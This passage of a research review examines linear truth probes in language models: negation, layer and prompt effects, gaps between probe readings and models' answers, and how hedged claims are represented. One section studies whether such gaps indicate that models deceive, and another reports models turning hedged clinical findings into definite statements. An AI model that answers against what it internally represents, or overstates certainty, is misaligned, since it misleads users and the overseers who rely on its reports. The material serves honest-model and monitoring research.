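The lengths of $t_G$ and $t_P$ also change between layers of the same model. Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on the negated versions. On new affirmative sentences, the probes from layer 4 onwards were almost perfect. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, while those from the middle layers worked well.

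To find out why, the researchers measured how much of the variance related to truth lies along each of the two directions:

| Layer (of 32) | Share along $t_P$ | Share along $t_G$ |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | falling | larger than $t_P$ |

These figures agree well with the formula. Variance grows with the square of length, so the shares at layer 7 suggest that $t_P$ is roughly twice as long as $t_G$ there, as in the first row of the worked example. The formula predicts that transfer to negated sentences changes from reversed to correct where the two lengths are equal. The lengths are equal around layer 12, between the layers where the readings were reversed and those where they were correct.

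*Truth is Universal* analysed layer 12 of this kind of model, where both directions matter equally. Poulis and colleagues conclude that its two-dimensional picture captures a "stage of transition" in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. The picture is incomplete even at layer 12, because about a third of the variance lies along neither direction.

Poulis and colleagues also write that the early probes mainly capture the polarity of the sentence. This can't be quite right, because a probe that detected only polarity would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on negated sentences, and the early probes have one near 0.

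Results from other models support the idea of a passing stage. Marks and Tegmark saw the same sequence in LLaMA-2-13B, where the directions were first opposite, then at right angles, then aligned. Something similar happens when a statement follows other text. *How Context Shapes Truth* compared truth directions with and without context in four models and found them roughly at right angles in early layers and closer together in middle layers.

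But the stage where the reading reverses doesn't end at the same depth in every model, and may not end at all in some. Vicidomini found a near-total reversal halfway through Qwen2.5-1.5B, the depth at which $t_G$ had already overtaken $t_P$ in the Llama model. In Laubrock's two base models, probes trained on simple affirmative statements also ranked negated ones in reverse. Bao and colleagues found that the affirmative and general truth directions are more closely aligned in more capable models, so TTPD should add little there. This alignment makes sense if $t_P$ is short in those models, because the affirmative direction, $t_G + t_P$, is then nearly the same as $t_G$.

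Reading a later layer can therefore be an alternative to TTPD, but only a test on negated sentences shows whether a given layer is late enough. Accuracy on affirmative sentences doesn't show this, since it was already near its maximum at layer 4. The separation measure that Bao and colleagues used to choose a layer isn't reliable either, because Poulis and colleagues found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks.

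### Instructions change the direction too

The probes discussed so far read standalone sentences. Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each sentence and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes at the final colon. For simple, negated and joined statements about cities, the directions of these probes were almost at right angles to those of probes trained on bare sentences. The bare-sentence probes also lost much of their accuracy on the new prompts at certain layers, on both affirmative and negated sentences. But probes trained with differently worded instructions had similar directions to one another.

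Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference to the probe directions. Removing the word "Answer", so that only the question came before the sentence, brought them close to those for bare sentences again. A likely explanation is that at "Answer:" the model is preparing its reply, so a probe there partly reads the coming "yes" or "no". This is a guess, because the study did not examine the models' replies. Control prompts with irrelevant text before the sentence also shifted the directions, though less.

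Instructions sometimes made probes more general. A probe trained on sums with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", transferred poorly to bare city sentences at layer 25, but with instructions it reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on affirmative, negated and joined city sentences. Even with instructions, probes trained on simple facts did badly on statements that require counting, such as how many of five cities are in Germany. So even a probe that handles "not" correctly on bare sentences needs retesting when the prompt around them changes.

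### Is $t_G$ a basic feature?

The repair removes one property that was mixed up with truth in the training data, and there may be others. In a public exchange about *Truth is Universal*, a reader asked whether $t_G$ is an elementary feature that the model uses or a combination of more specific ones. One of the reader's examples was a feature that correlates positively with truth in other languages but negatively in French.

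The algebra is the same as for negation. Let $e$ be +1 for English text and −1 for French, and suppose that the direction learned as $t_G$ is really the sum of a truly general direction $t_0$ and a language-dependent one, $t_E$. Then

$$h = \mu + \tau\, t_0 + \tau e\, t_E + \tau p\, t_P$$

Training on English sentences of both polarities removes $t_P$ from the probe's direction but leaves $t_0 + t_E$. In French, true and false statements separate along $t_0 - t_E$, so the repaired probe would reverse if $t_E$ were longer than $t_0$. Adding French sentences to the training data would fix this, but a researcher would have to suspect already that language mattered.

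One of the researchers replied that they could not rule this out. The researcher noted that they had learned $t_G$ from simple statements on a few topics, all ending in a full stop, and that it still worked on new topics, new types of statement, realistic scenarios and other final tokens, such as an exclamation mark. The researcher agreed that they would need to test many more kinds of text to be highly confident, and doubted whether elementary features exist at all.

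Later evidence suggests that the truth direction $t_G$ is general only to a degree. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that directions for different types of truth overlap only partly and range from general to specific. Probes trained on factual truth failed to detect sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual truth. Training on all the types together still produced a general direction. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) found several directions that each help a model tell true statements from false ones.

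Vicidomini's results show that a single direction can lose information about truth even when every sentence is affirmative. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, one direction had an AUROC of 0.938, close to the 0.989 of a probe that could use the whole activation. On a mix of two harder datasets, the single direction's AUROC fell to 0.638, while the full probe's was 0.841. The activations contained much of the information, but no single direction worked well for all the material.

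The formula also treats true and false as exact opposites, since $\tau$ only changes sign. With two balanced classes this always holds, because subtracting the overall average puts the two class averages at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate "is true" and "is false" directions, with a third class for statements that are neither, and found that the two directions were not exact opposites.

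### Hedges, double negation and long texts

The formula allows only two values each for $\tau$ and $p$, so it cannot represent a hedged claim such as "Paris is possibly in Spain". A hedge could shorten the shift along $t_G$, act like a weak negation, or move the activation in some new direction. TTPD's training data contain no hedges, so they give no evidence about which of these happens.

Double negation is less of a problem for the formula, but TTPD's training sentences contain at most one negation. "It is not the case that Paris is not in France" is true exactly when its core claim is true, so it should have $p = +1$ and behave like an affirmative sentence. For that to happen, the model would have to combine both negations before the layer that the probe reads. If the model represents only that the sentence contains a negation, $p$ might still be −1, and the reading of a probe trained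 on plain sentences could then reverse. A reading along $t_G$ alone should be correct either way, provided that the formula still holds for such sentences.

Longer texts are a problem for any probe that reads only the last token. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie but did poorly on longer conversations in which the lie came earlier. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation improved the results, perhaps because it gave the model a consistent place to gather information about what came before. The TTPD paper also lists longer contexts as an unsolved problem.

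## Does the model's answer use the truth that a probe can read?

A model can misjudge a negated statement for two reasons. Its activations may not represent whether the statement is true, in which case no probe can recover it. Or the activations may represent it, but the model doesn't use that information in its answer, which is a failure of readout.

Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six families of open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each family has a base model and a post-trained version, trained further as an assistant. The test used 748 pairs of negated statements about cities, each pairing a true statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with a false one. The prompt asked whether the statement was true or false and ended with "Answer:".

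Laubrock scored each answer by the log-odds of "True" against "False", so d′ measures how well these scores rank the statements, even if the model always gives the same answer. The probes read the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the layers. With 748 pairs, the highest possible d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answer, base | Answer, after supervised fine-tuning | Answer, final version |
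|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

The probes were perfect on every base model and scored at least 4.31 on every final version. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had an AUROC of only about 0.71, and the Apertus base model's answers were reversed, at about 0.27. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, corrected both. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models needed no correction, presumably because their original training text included instruction-like material, Laubrock suggests. The Gemma results are less reliable because the base models put only about a fifth to a quarter of their probability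 on "True" and "False".

The gap between the probe and the model's answers was much smaller on affirmative statements about diverse facts. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79, against 2.15 for the probe, and fine-tuning hardly changed them. Laubrock's explanation is that these statements only require the model to know the fact, and missing knowledge limits both the probe and the answer. The negated statements also require the model to combine a fact it knows with "not".

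However, the perfect probe scores are weaker evidence than they seem. Every statement given to these probes was negated, so "true" always meant "the core claim is false". A probe could score perfectly by reading the core claim's truth value and reversing it, even if the model had never combined the claim with "not" (even if $t_G$ were zero). A single probe for both affirmative and negated statements would be a better test. Such a probe works in some other models, including Qwen3-32B.

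Laubrock's transfer test also suggests that fine-tuning changed more than the readout. For each version of a model, a new probe was trained on simple affirmative statements and then tested on negated ones. Its readings were reversed for the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models (−1.28 and −1.43) but correct after fine-tuning (+0.69 and +3.05). Fine-tuning must therefore have changed the activations at the end of the prompt, a change that a probe already at its maximum could not show.

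Laubrock thinks the base models' answers may have depended on whether the city and country belong together. This is consistent with the Apertus results, but it can't fully explain OLMo 2's answers, which leaned the right way while the affirmative probe leaned the wrong way.

### Where fine-tuning repairs the answer

The base and fine-tuned versions of a model have the same structure and started from the same weights, so Laubrock could combine layers from both into hybrids, a technique called model stitching. The hybrids in the table take their lower layers from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned one. Both versions have 32 layers, and the scores are d′ on 300 pairs.

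| Layers from the base version | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.20 | 4.15 |
| 1–8 | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| 1–12 | – | 1.33 |
| 1–16 | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| all | 0.63 | −0.87 |

The repair remains when the first eight layers come from the base version but disappears when the first sixteen do, so it depends mainly on layers 9 to 16. In the reverse arrangement, with fine-tuned layers below base layers, Apertus showed part of the repair with eight fine-tuned layers (1.21) and all of it with twelve (4.15). These layers come before the late attention heads that favour affirmative answers, so the repair probably involves more than weakening those heads. One OLMo 2 hybrid scored higher than both models it was built from, so combining layers can itself affect the score. Stitching shows which weights the repair depends on, but not where the model computes the improved answer.

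To find out which tokens matter, Laubrock used activation patching, running the same prompt through both versions and copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one layer and one group of tokens at a time. The table gives the share of the repair that each transfer produced on 100 pairs. For the Gemma models, the activations came from the final post-trained version.

| Model | Most that the statement's tokens transferred | Where the tokens after the statement transferred nearly everything |
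|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (32 layers) | 82%, layer 12 | layer 16 |
| Gemma 3 12B (48 layers) | 45%, layer 12 | layer 20 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B (32 layers) | 23%, layer 14 | layer 10 |
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 19%, layer 11 | layer 20 |

By about the middle of each network, the repair was at the tokens after the statement, which hold the instruction to answer with one word and the final "Answer:". In OLMo 2, it appeared first in the statement itself, whereas in Apertus most of it appeared directly at the tokens after the statement. Replacing only the statement's activations at layer 12 of OLMo 2's base model with those from the fine-tuned model raised d′ from 0.34 to 2.59. All the layers above were still those of the base model, so they could evidently use a negated statement correctly once it was represented as in the fine-tuned model.

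In the Gemma models, the statement's activations can matter even when copying them transfers only a small share of the repair. When Laubrock copied them in the other direction, from the base version of Gemma 3 4B into the post-trained one at layer 11, d′ fell from 3.42 to 0.09. In Gemma 3 12B, the tokens before the statement, which contain the question, accounted for 90% of the repair at layer 16.

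Laubrock also tested prompts with the statement before the question. The base models did even worse, with a d′ of −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus, while the fine-tuned versions still scored 3.42 and 4.54. In OLMo 2, the activations at the statement's tokens still transferred up to 75% of the repair. The model forms these activations before it reaches the question, so fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, regardless of the task. The paper's title, "Represented but misread", therefore describes Apertus better than OLMo 2.

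### Gaps that come from a misplaced cut-off

Some gaps between probe and answer arise simply because the model's answer uses the wrong cut-off. Suppose a model's log-odds for "True" are −3 for a true statement and −5 for a false one. It answers "False" to both because both values are below 0, but a cut-off at −4 would get both right. If the values were swapped, no cut-off would get both right, because the false statement would score higher than the true one.

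Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most "hidden knowledge" is of the first kind. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and most of the others differed from a valid conclusion only by a negation. The model answered "YES" every time. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.964, but the model's log-odds reached 0.887, and moving the cut-off for a "YES" on those log-odds raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In the 4-billion-parameter version, the probe and the log-odds scored almost the same, at 0.989 and 0.979.

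This account explains only part of what happened with the negated statements. If true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, the best accuracy that any cut-off can achieve is

$$\text{best accuracy} = \Phi(d'/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. An AUROC of 0.887 corresponds to a d′ of 1.71 and a best accuracy of 80%, close to the 81% that Villuri and colleagues observed. The OLMo 2 base model, with a d′ of 0.80, could reach only about 66%. Both it and the Apertus base model answered "False" almost always, so their cut-offs were badly placed too, but correcting the cut-off would leave most of OLMo 2's gap to the probe. It would not help Apertus at all. Laubrock makes this point against the cut-off account, since a shift in the cut-off cannot push d′ below zero.

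Villuri and colleagues also found a reversal when they asked the 4-billion-parameter model to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise. With one order of the options, the AUROC of its log-odds fell to 0.03. Only the answer labels had changed, so the model must have matched its judgments to the wrong letters.

To check how much their probe's success depended on the premises, they also tested a probe on activations from the conclusion alone. It still reached 0.933 on conclusions made false by a negation, probably because many negated conclusions are implausible in themselves. On conclusions that swapped who did what to whom, it reached only 0.592, while the probe with the premises reached 0.915. A high score on negated sentences may therefore reflect how odd the sentences sound.

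### Do readings follow a negated premise?

A model can check "Paris is not in Spain" against what it learned in training, but the truth of many claims depends on the text before them. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probe readings respond properly to that preceding text. In one of their prompts, the premise is that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes a picture, and the claim to judge is "The children are wet". In the negated version, the premise is that the description is incorrect.

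The table gives a logistic regression probe's average readings on Llama-2-7B, at its most accurate layer, for claims that the premise supports.

| Material | Probe's training texts | Premise affirmed | Premise negated | No premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| School science | with affirmed premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Pictures | without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
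| Pictures | with affirmed premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

A negated premise raised the reading above the level without a premise in every row, which should not happen if the model treats the text as true. This is defensible for the science questions, because the premises are facts such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere", which the model may have learned are true regardless of the prompt. That explanation does not work for the picture descriptions, because the model has never seen the pictures. There, the reading depended far more on what the premise described than on whether the text affirmed or denied it. The probe trained without premises even gave a slightly higher reading after a denial than after an affirmation.

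Irrelevant context also had large effects. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences, then divided the resulting change in the probe's reading by the change the real premise caused. For the science probe trained without premises, this ratio averaged 1.04 for random characters and 0.90 for unrelated sentences, so irrelevant text moved the readings about as much as the real premise did. Training with affirmed premises reduced the averages to 0.52 and 0.58. The ratio exaggerates the problem for claims that the real premise barely affected, but the researchers limited this by using trimmed averages.

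In OLMo-7B's later layers, the instruction-tuned version responded more strongly than the base version to whether a premise was affirmed or negated. This agrees with Laubrock's results on a later OLMo model. The probe directions also had some causal role. When the researchers moved the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in Llama-2-13B, the readings of supported claims fell by up to about ten percentage points. But they measured this effect along the same direction in which they had moved the activations, so it is little evidence about the model's answers.

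### Do activations hold more than answers reveal?

Many researchers have concluded that models encode information their answers don't use. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors better than existing methods by probing the tokens that contain the exact answer. However, their probes generalised only across tasks that need similar skills. According to *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on activations and a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text output. With transfer learning, this worked even for statistics without labels.

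The evidence for hidden knowledge depends heavily on the baseline the probe is compared with. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, fitted a direction to 50 labelled questions and used it to choose between answers. It beat the model's own scoring by up to 32 percentage points on factual multiple-choice tests. That scoring rated each answer separately by the probability of its text, which can penalise a correct answer with unusual wording.

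The lead was even larger, at 38 to 52 points, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But a direction fitted to labelled examples from that set might reflect the wording of the benchmark's true answers.

Other recent results give less support to the idea of hidden knowledge:

- In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to signals from the output improved error detection reliably, but only by 0.0016 to 0.0596 in AUROC.
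- *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports gains of about three percentage points or less in predicting whether an answer is correct, and points out that correctness is a relation between the output and the world, which a model need not represent.
- Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted a model's correctness about as well from other models' activations as from its own, at least on standard tests.
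- Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model recalled knowledge, and that some false answers look much like true ones internally.

These studies mostly test whether a model answers factual questions correctly. If the model hasn't learned a fact, that limits the probe as much as the answer. The negated statements are different because the models had learned where the cities were. So some base models can have a large gap between probe and answer on negation but a small one on most factual questions. Even on negation, two base models had no gap, and post-training closed most or all of it in the other four. All these models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the strongest ones.

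### What a gap says about honesty

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) had already asked whether such gaps mean that models lie. They sorted the disagreements between probes and answers in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. In "confabulation", the model is confidently wrong while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", the probe and the model do well on different questions. They used "deception" only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model confidently wrong, and made no claim about intent.

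Only one of Liu and colleagues' three datasets, a collection of factual assertions called CREAK, produced many cases of "deception". The two models' answers on CREAK were right 50.4% and 51.1% of the time, but a misplaced cut-off would also produce this result. The comparison also favoured the probes, because they had learned from labelled examples and the models had not. After GPT2-XL was fine-tuned on the same kind of questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets, including CREAK.

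A gap can also arise when all the training data is correct. Laubrock asked the six model families whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and found that post-training made the answers worse by an average of 0.34 in d′. Laubrock also searched two fine-tuning collections. Both contained thousands of statements to judge as true or false, but neither seemed to contain the task of telling human texts from AI texts.

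To test whether training data could set the direction of the readout, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on ordinary conversations and about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. This training did not reward deception. The fine-tuned model judged new news texts almost perfectly (d′ of 4.28) but ranked chat messages in reverse (−0.58), although a probe could still separate them (1.32). The features that indicated AI authorship in the news texts indicated the opposite in the chats.

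When a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, someone with access to the activations could get a better answer than the model gives to that prompt. Calling the model's answer dishonest requires more evidence, such as the model answering correctly when asked neutrally but falsely when the context rewards a falsehood. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models failed on a neutral question, so their failures don't provide that evidence.

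Agreement between a probe and the model's answer doesn't prove that the answer is honest or accurate either. In the Apertus base model, the probe trained on affirmative statements and the model's answers both tended to rank false negated statements above true ones. Checking the answers against that probe would therefore have seemed to confirm many wrong ones.

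## What does a truth probe read when a claim is hedged?

We can't say whether a probe scores "The patient may have pneumonia" correctly without deciding what the score should measure. Even a later scan showing whether the patient had pneumonia wouldn't tell us what score the sentence should have received when the doctor wrote it.

### Four quantities a reading might track

A probe's reading of a hedged claim could follow any of these:

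1. The truth of the core claim, which here is whether the patient has pneumonia.
2. The truth of the hedged claim as worded. In the standard analysis that Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) describe in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, "It might be raining" is true if it is raining in at least one of the situations that the evidence leaves open.
3. The writer's commitment to the core claim. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure this as the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only from the text.
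4. The model's own confidence in the core claim. Yona and colleagues estimate it by sampling 20 more answers to the same question and counting the share that don't contradict the claim.

The sentence "Sydney may be the capital of Australia" distinguishes between these (the capital is Canberra). The last two rows of the table assume that the hedge is an ordinary "may" and that the model has learned the right answer.

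| Quantity | "Sydney may be the capital" | "Canberra may be the capital" | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the core claim | false | true | AUROC against the facts |
| Truth of the hedged claim | true only if the speaker's evidence leaves Sydney open | true | AUROC, once the tester has specified what the speaker knows |
| Writer's commitment | weak | equally weak | distance from people's ratings of the hedge |
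| Model's confidence | low | high | distance from the share of sampled answers that agree |

The choice of which quantity to test against can decide whether a probe passes. In a set of "may" sentences about capitals, half of them with true core claims, a probe that follows the core claim perfectly has an AUROC of 1 against the facts. A probe that follows the writer's commitment perfectly has an AUROC of 0.5 against the same labels, because "may" expresses the same commitment every time. If the writer knows no geography, every sentence is true as worded, so an AUROC for truth as worded can't be calculated because there are no false sentences. The truth of the core claim and the model's confidence in it usually agree on well-known facts, but a model that had picked up the common mistake that Sydney is Australia's capital would be confident in a false claim.

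No published study seems to have trained a truth probe on plain facts and then run it on hedged versions of the same facts, so there is no direct evidence about which quantity truth probes follow. Bao and colleagues came closest, testing probes on logical transformations, question answering and statements in context, but not on hedges. Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) noted in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* that nobody had carefully examined what models' activations encode about the language of uncertainty.

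### An attempt to locate hedges in activations

Sridhar, Ravi and Ghosh (2025), in *Mapping Clinical Doubt*, set out to find where models represent hedges in medical text, with pairs like "is consistent with" and "may be consistent with". Their measure, Model Sensitivity to Uncertainty (MSU), is the average distance between the activations for the certain and uncertain versions of a sentence at layer $\ell$:

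$$\text{MSU}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert h_i^{(\ell,\,\text{certain})} - h_i^{(\ell,\,\text{uncertain})}\right\rVert_2$$

Sridhar and colleagues tested it on three chat models with about a billion parameters or fewer, using 3,114 pairs. MSU rose with depth in all three models. In Llama-3.2-1B, it rose from 2.7 in the first layer to 32.0 in the last. They conclude that deeper layers progressively encode uncertainty.

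The experiment can't support that conclusion. Although the paper describes the sentences as clinical, they come from a collection of policy claims that Anthropic built to study persuasion. A typical prompt blanks out a word in "Governments and technology companies must do more to protect online privacy and security" and offers two replacements, "A) Must" and "B) Might". The two versions of a prompt are identical except that one ends in "(A" and the other in "(B", and the researchers read the activation at that final letter. The different letters would put some distance between the activations even if both options meant the same thing. The study has no control pair with two equally certain options, such as "must" and "has to", which would have shown how much of the distance came from the letter.

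The distance may also rise with depth simply because activations tend to get longer in later layers. Doubling the length of both activations doubles the distance between them. The researchers also plotted the main directions of variation using principal component analysis, and saw the "certain" and "uncertain" clusters swap places between layers. They interpreted this as a reorganisation of meaning, but the method assigns the positive and negative ends of each direction arbitrarily, so the clusters can swap without any change in the model.

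Changing "must" to "might" in that sentence is a further problem because it turns an obligation into a prediction. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) studies how models distinguish these two senses of "may" and "must". It leaves open whether models with more than 6.9 billion parameters could do so without rich context.

Even a well-controlled MSU would only measure the size of a shift, not whether it affects a truth probe. With the toy weights $w = (2, -1)$, a hedge that moved the activation by (1, 2) would add about 2.24 to the distance, but the probe's total would not change, because 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0.

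### A feature for conjecture

Better evidence that models represent hedging comes from a sparse autoencoder. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained a single dictionary of features for four base models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 families, and searched it for 13 kinds of concept, using eight matched pairs of texts for each. A feature passed only if it responded more strongly to the concept in all four models and if the passages that activated it most in other text also fitted the concept.

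Most candidate features failed. One of the six reported features is labelled "epistemic hedging: conjecture and possibility". It is active on "perhaps" in a sentence about Egyptian measurements and on "be" in a sentence about Namibian elephants, "this may be the key to their salvation". The second example suggests that the feature does more than detect the hedging word. A separate feature responds to the conditional "would", much as clinical schemes separate possible from hypothetical problems.

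The hedging feature is less clear-cut than the conditional one. When Ognev and colleagues connected three more models to the finished dictionary, the hedging feature's activations in the new models correlated with those in the original four at 0.74 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 to 0.99 for the conditional feature. Some of the hedging feature's published top examples, such as "Seventy percent of the cases have occurred in eight states", also contain no hedge, though the researchers may have matched those activations to the wrong sentence.

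The feature responds to the wording, so it reflects how strongly the writer commits to the claim. It would presumably be as active on "Sydney may be the capital" as on "Canberra may be the capital". The study did not compare the feature with a truth direction, so a hedge could activate it strongly without changing a truth probe's output.

### Plausible events are different from hedged claims

A model can also represent how possible an event is when the sentence has no hedge at all. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied four categories:

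- probable: chilling a drink using ice
- improbable: chilling a drink using snow
- impossible: chilling a drink using fire
- inconceivable: chilling a drink using yesterday

Each pair of categories has one direction, which is the average difference between activations at the final full stop of matched sentences. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted sentences from other datasets at least as well as the probability of the text did. Models learned the coarse distinctions earlier in training, separating inconceivable sentences from the rest first and improbable sentences from impossible ones last.

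Lepori and colleagues then used three of the directions in Gemma-2-9B to predict what share of people would call an event possible:

| "Someone is about to stay awake for…" | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from text probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.94 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| 5 days | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| 5 years | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

A plausibility direction reflects what a sentence describes. "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient may have pneumonia" describe the same condition, so there is no obvious reason for the direction to separate them. If a truth probe partly follows plausibility, its reading of a hedged diagnosis would depend on how ordinary the diagnosis is, however strongly the doctor commits to it.

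The results suggest that intermediate scores along a linear direction can be meaningful. The directions came from clear-cut examples, yet sentences that people disagreed about tended to lie between the clusters. A truth probe trained only on clearly true and clearly false sentences might therefore give doubtful ones intermediate scores, but nobody has shown this for hedged ones.

### How models judge hedged falsehoods

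In *On Fact and Frequency*, van de Sande, Acar and colleagues (2025) tested how much hedging a false claim affects a model's judgment of it. They collected false claims about the climate and kept those that a model correctly labelled false. They then rewrote each one in six uncertain forms and asked the model to classify the new versions as true or false. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V2 16B, are all old by now.

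The models still treated about three quarters of the rewritten claims as "false". The share that lost this label was 19% to 23% for claims rewritten as possible and 25% to 33% for claims rewritten as probable. If the models had responded to how strongly the writer commits to a claim, more of the "possible" claims should have lost the label, because a weaker claim is harder to call false. However, the difference between these two forms was not significant. Forms such as "It is believed that…" had the largest effect. The published counts imply that 44% to 50% of those claims lost the label.

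The 25% figure probably overstates the effect of hedging. The researchers started only with claims that the models had labelled false, so instability in the models' answers could only reduce the number of "false" labels. A rewording that kept the meaning might also have changed some labels, but the study didn't include one for comparison. It also counted every response other than "false" as a change, including responses that only repeated the question.

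Van de Sande and colleagues don't say how these sentences should be labeled, because they consider the truth value of the rewritten claims unclear or undefined. In most cases, the models' label matched the core claim regardless of the hedge. When the label did change, the model also tended to estimate that people make such statements more often, which hints that familiarity affects the labels.

### "Possible" often disappears in rewriting

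Models can also lose a hedge when they summarise or rewrite a text. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) built a benchmark for *Possible or Definite?* from 1,200 hospital documents with 9,184 findings, each paired with the phrase that signals its certainty. The five levels of certainty are certainly absent, probable, possible, indeterminate, and mentioned only as something to check. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b to summarise the documents for clinicians or rewrite them for patients. In some prompts, they also told the models to preserve uncertain statements.

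The percentages below cover only findings that remained in the output. With the plain prompts, that was between 33% and 55% of them.

| Task and prompt | Kept the original level | Became a definite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, plain | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, told to preserve uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Rewrite for patients, plain | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Rewrite for patients, told to preserve uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |

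Almost all the changes for which the direction was clear went towards certainty. Added hedging affected only about 1% to 2% of findings.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when Du and colleagues gave it definitions of the five levels and asked it to classify a single finding. It was right 78.4% of the time, with an F1 of 0.946 for "certainly absent" and 0.670 for "possible", the hardest level.

The gap resembles the readout failures on negated statements. The comparison is rough, though, because the classification test used a smaller sample with equal numbers from each level. Rules extracted the benchmark's findings and phrases, and two reviewers with medical backgrounds judged only 82% of the pairs they checked correct. These errors could lower the scores on both tasks. The result still gives some reason to expect that the activations contain more information about a hedge than the model's rewritten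 text suggests.

### A model's own hedges are weak evidence of its confidence

When the hedged claim is the model's own answer, a tester might hope to use the hedge as a label for the model's confidence. This works only if the two match. For an answer with a single claim, Yona and colleagues define the match as

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|$$

where decisiveness is the third quantity in the list above and confidence is the fourth. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" without a hedge, for a decisiveness of 1, but half of its other sampled answers contradict this. Its confidence is 0.5, and so is its faithfulness. Averaged evenly over all levels of confidence, a model that never hedges also scores 0.5. The leading models of early 2024 scored between 0.52 and 0.57 with an ordinary prompt. The best result with instructions to express uncertainty was 0.70.

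A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still consistently. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested this in 13 models by calculating each model's average confidence in the answers where it used a given hedge. On the same task, that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.08 to 0.16. On other tasks, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29.

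The order of the hedges looked stable across tasks when the calculation included "no hedge" as one of the expressions. For Qwen3-32B, for example, the rank correlation was 0.88 with "no hedge" included and 0.27 without it. The model was reliably more confident when it didn't hedge, but its choice of hedge revealed much less about its confidence.

A hedge is only a weak sign that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones, but 75.3% of all wrong answers contained no hedge. The degree of hedging separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.56.

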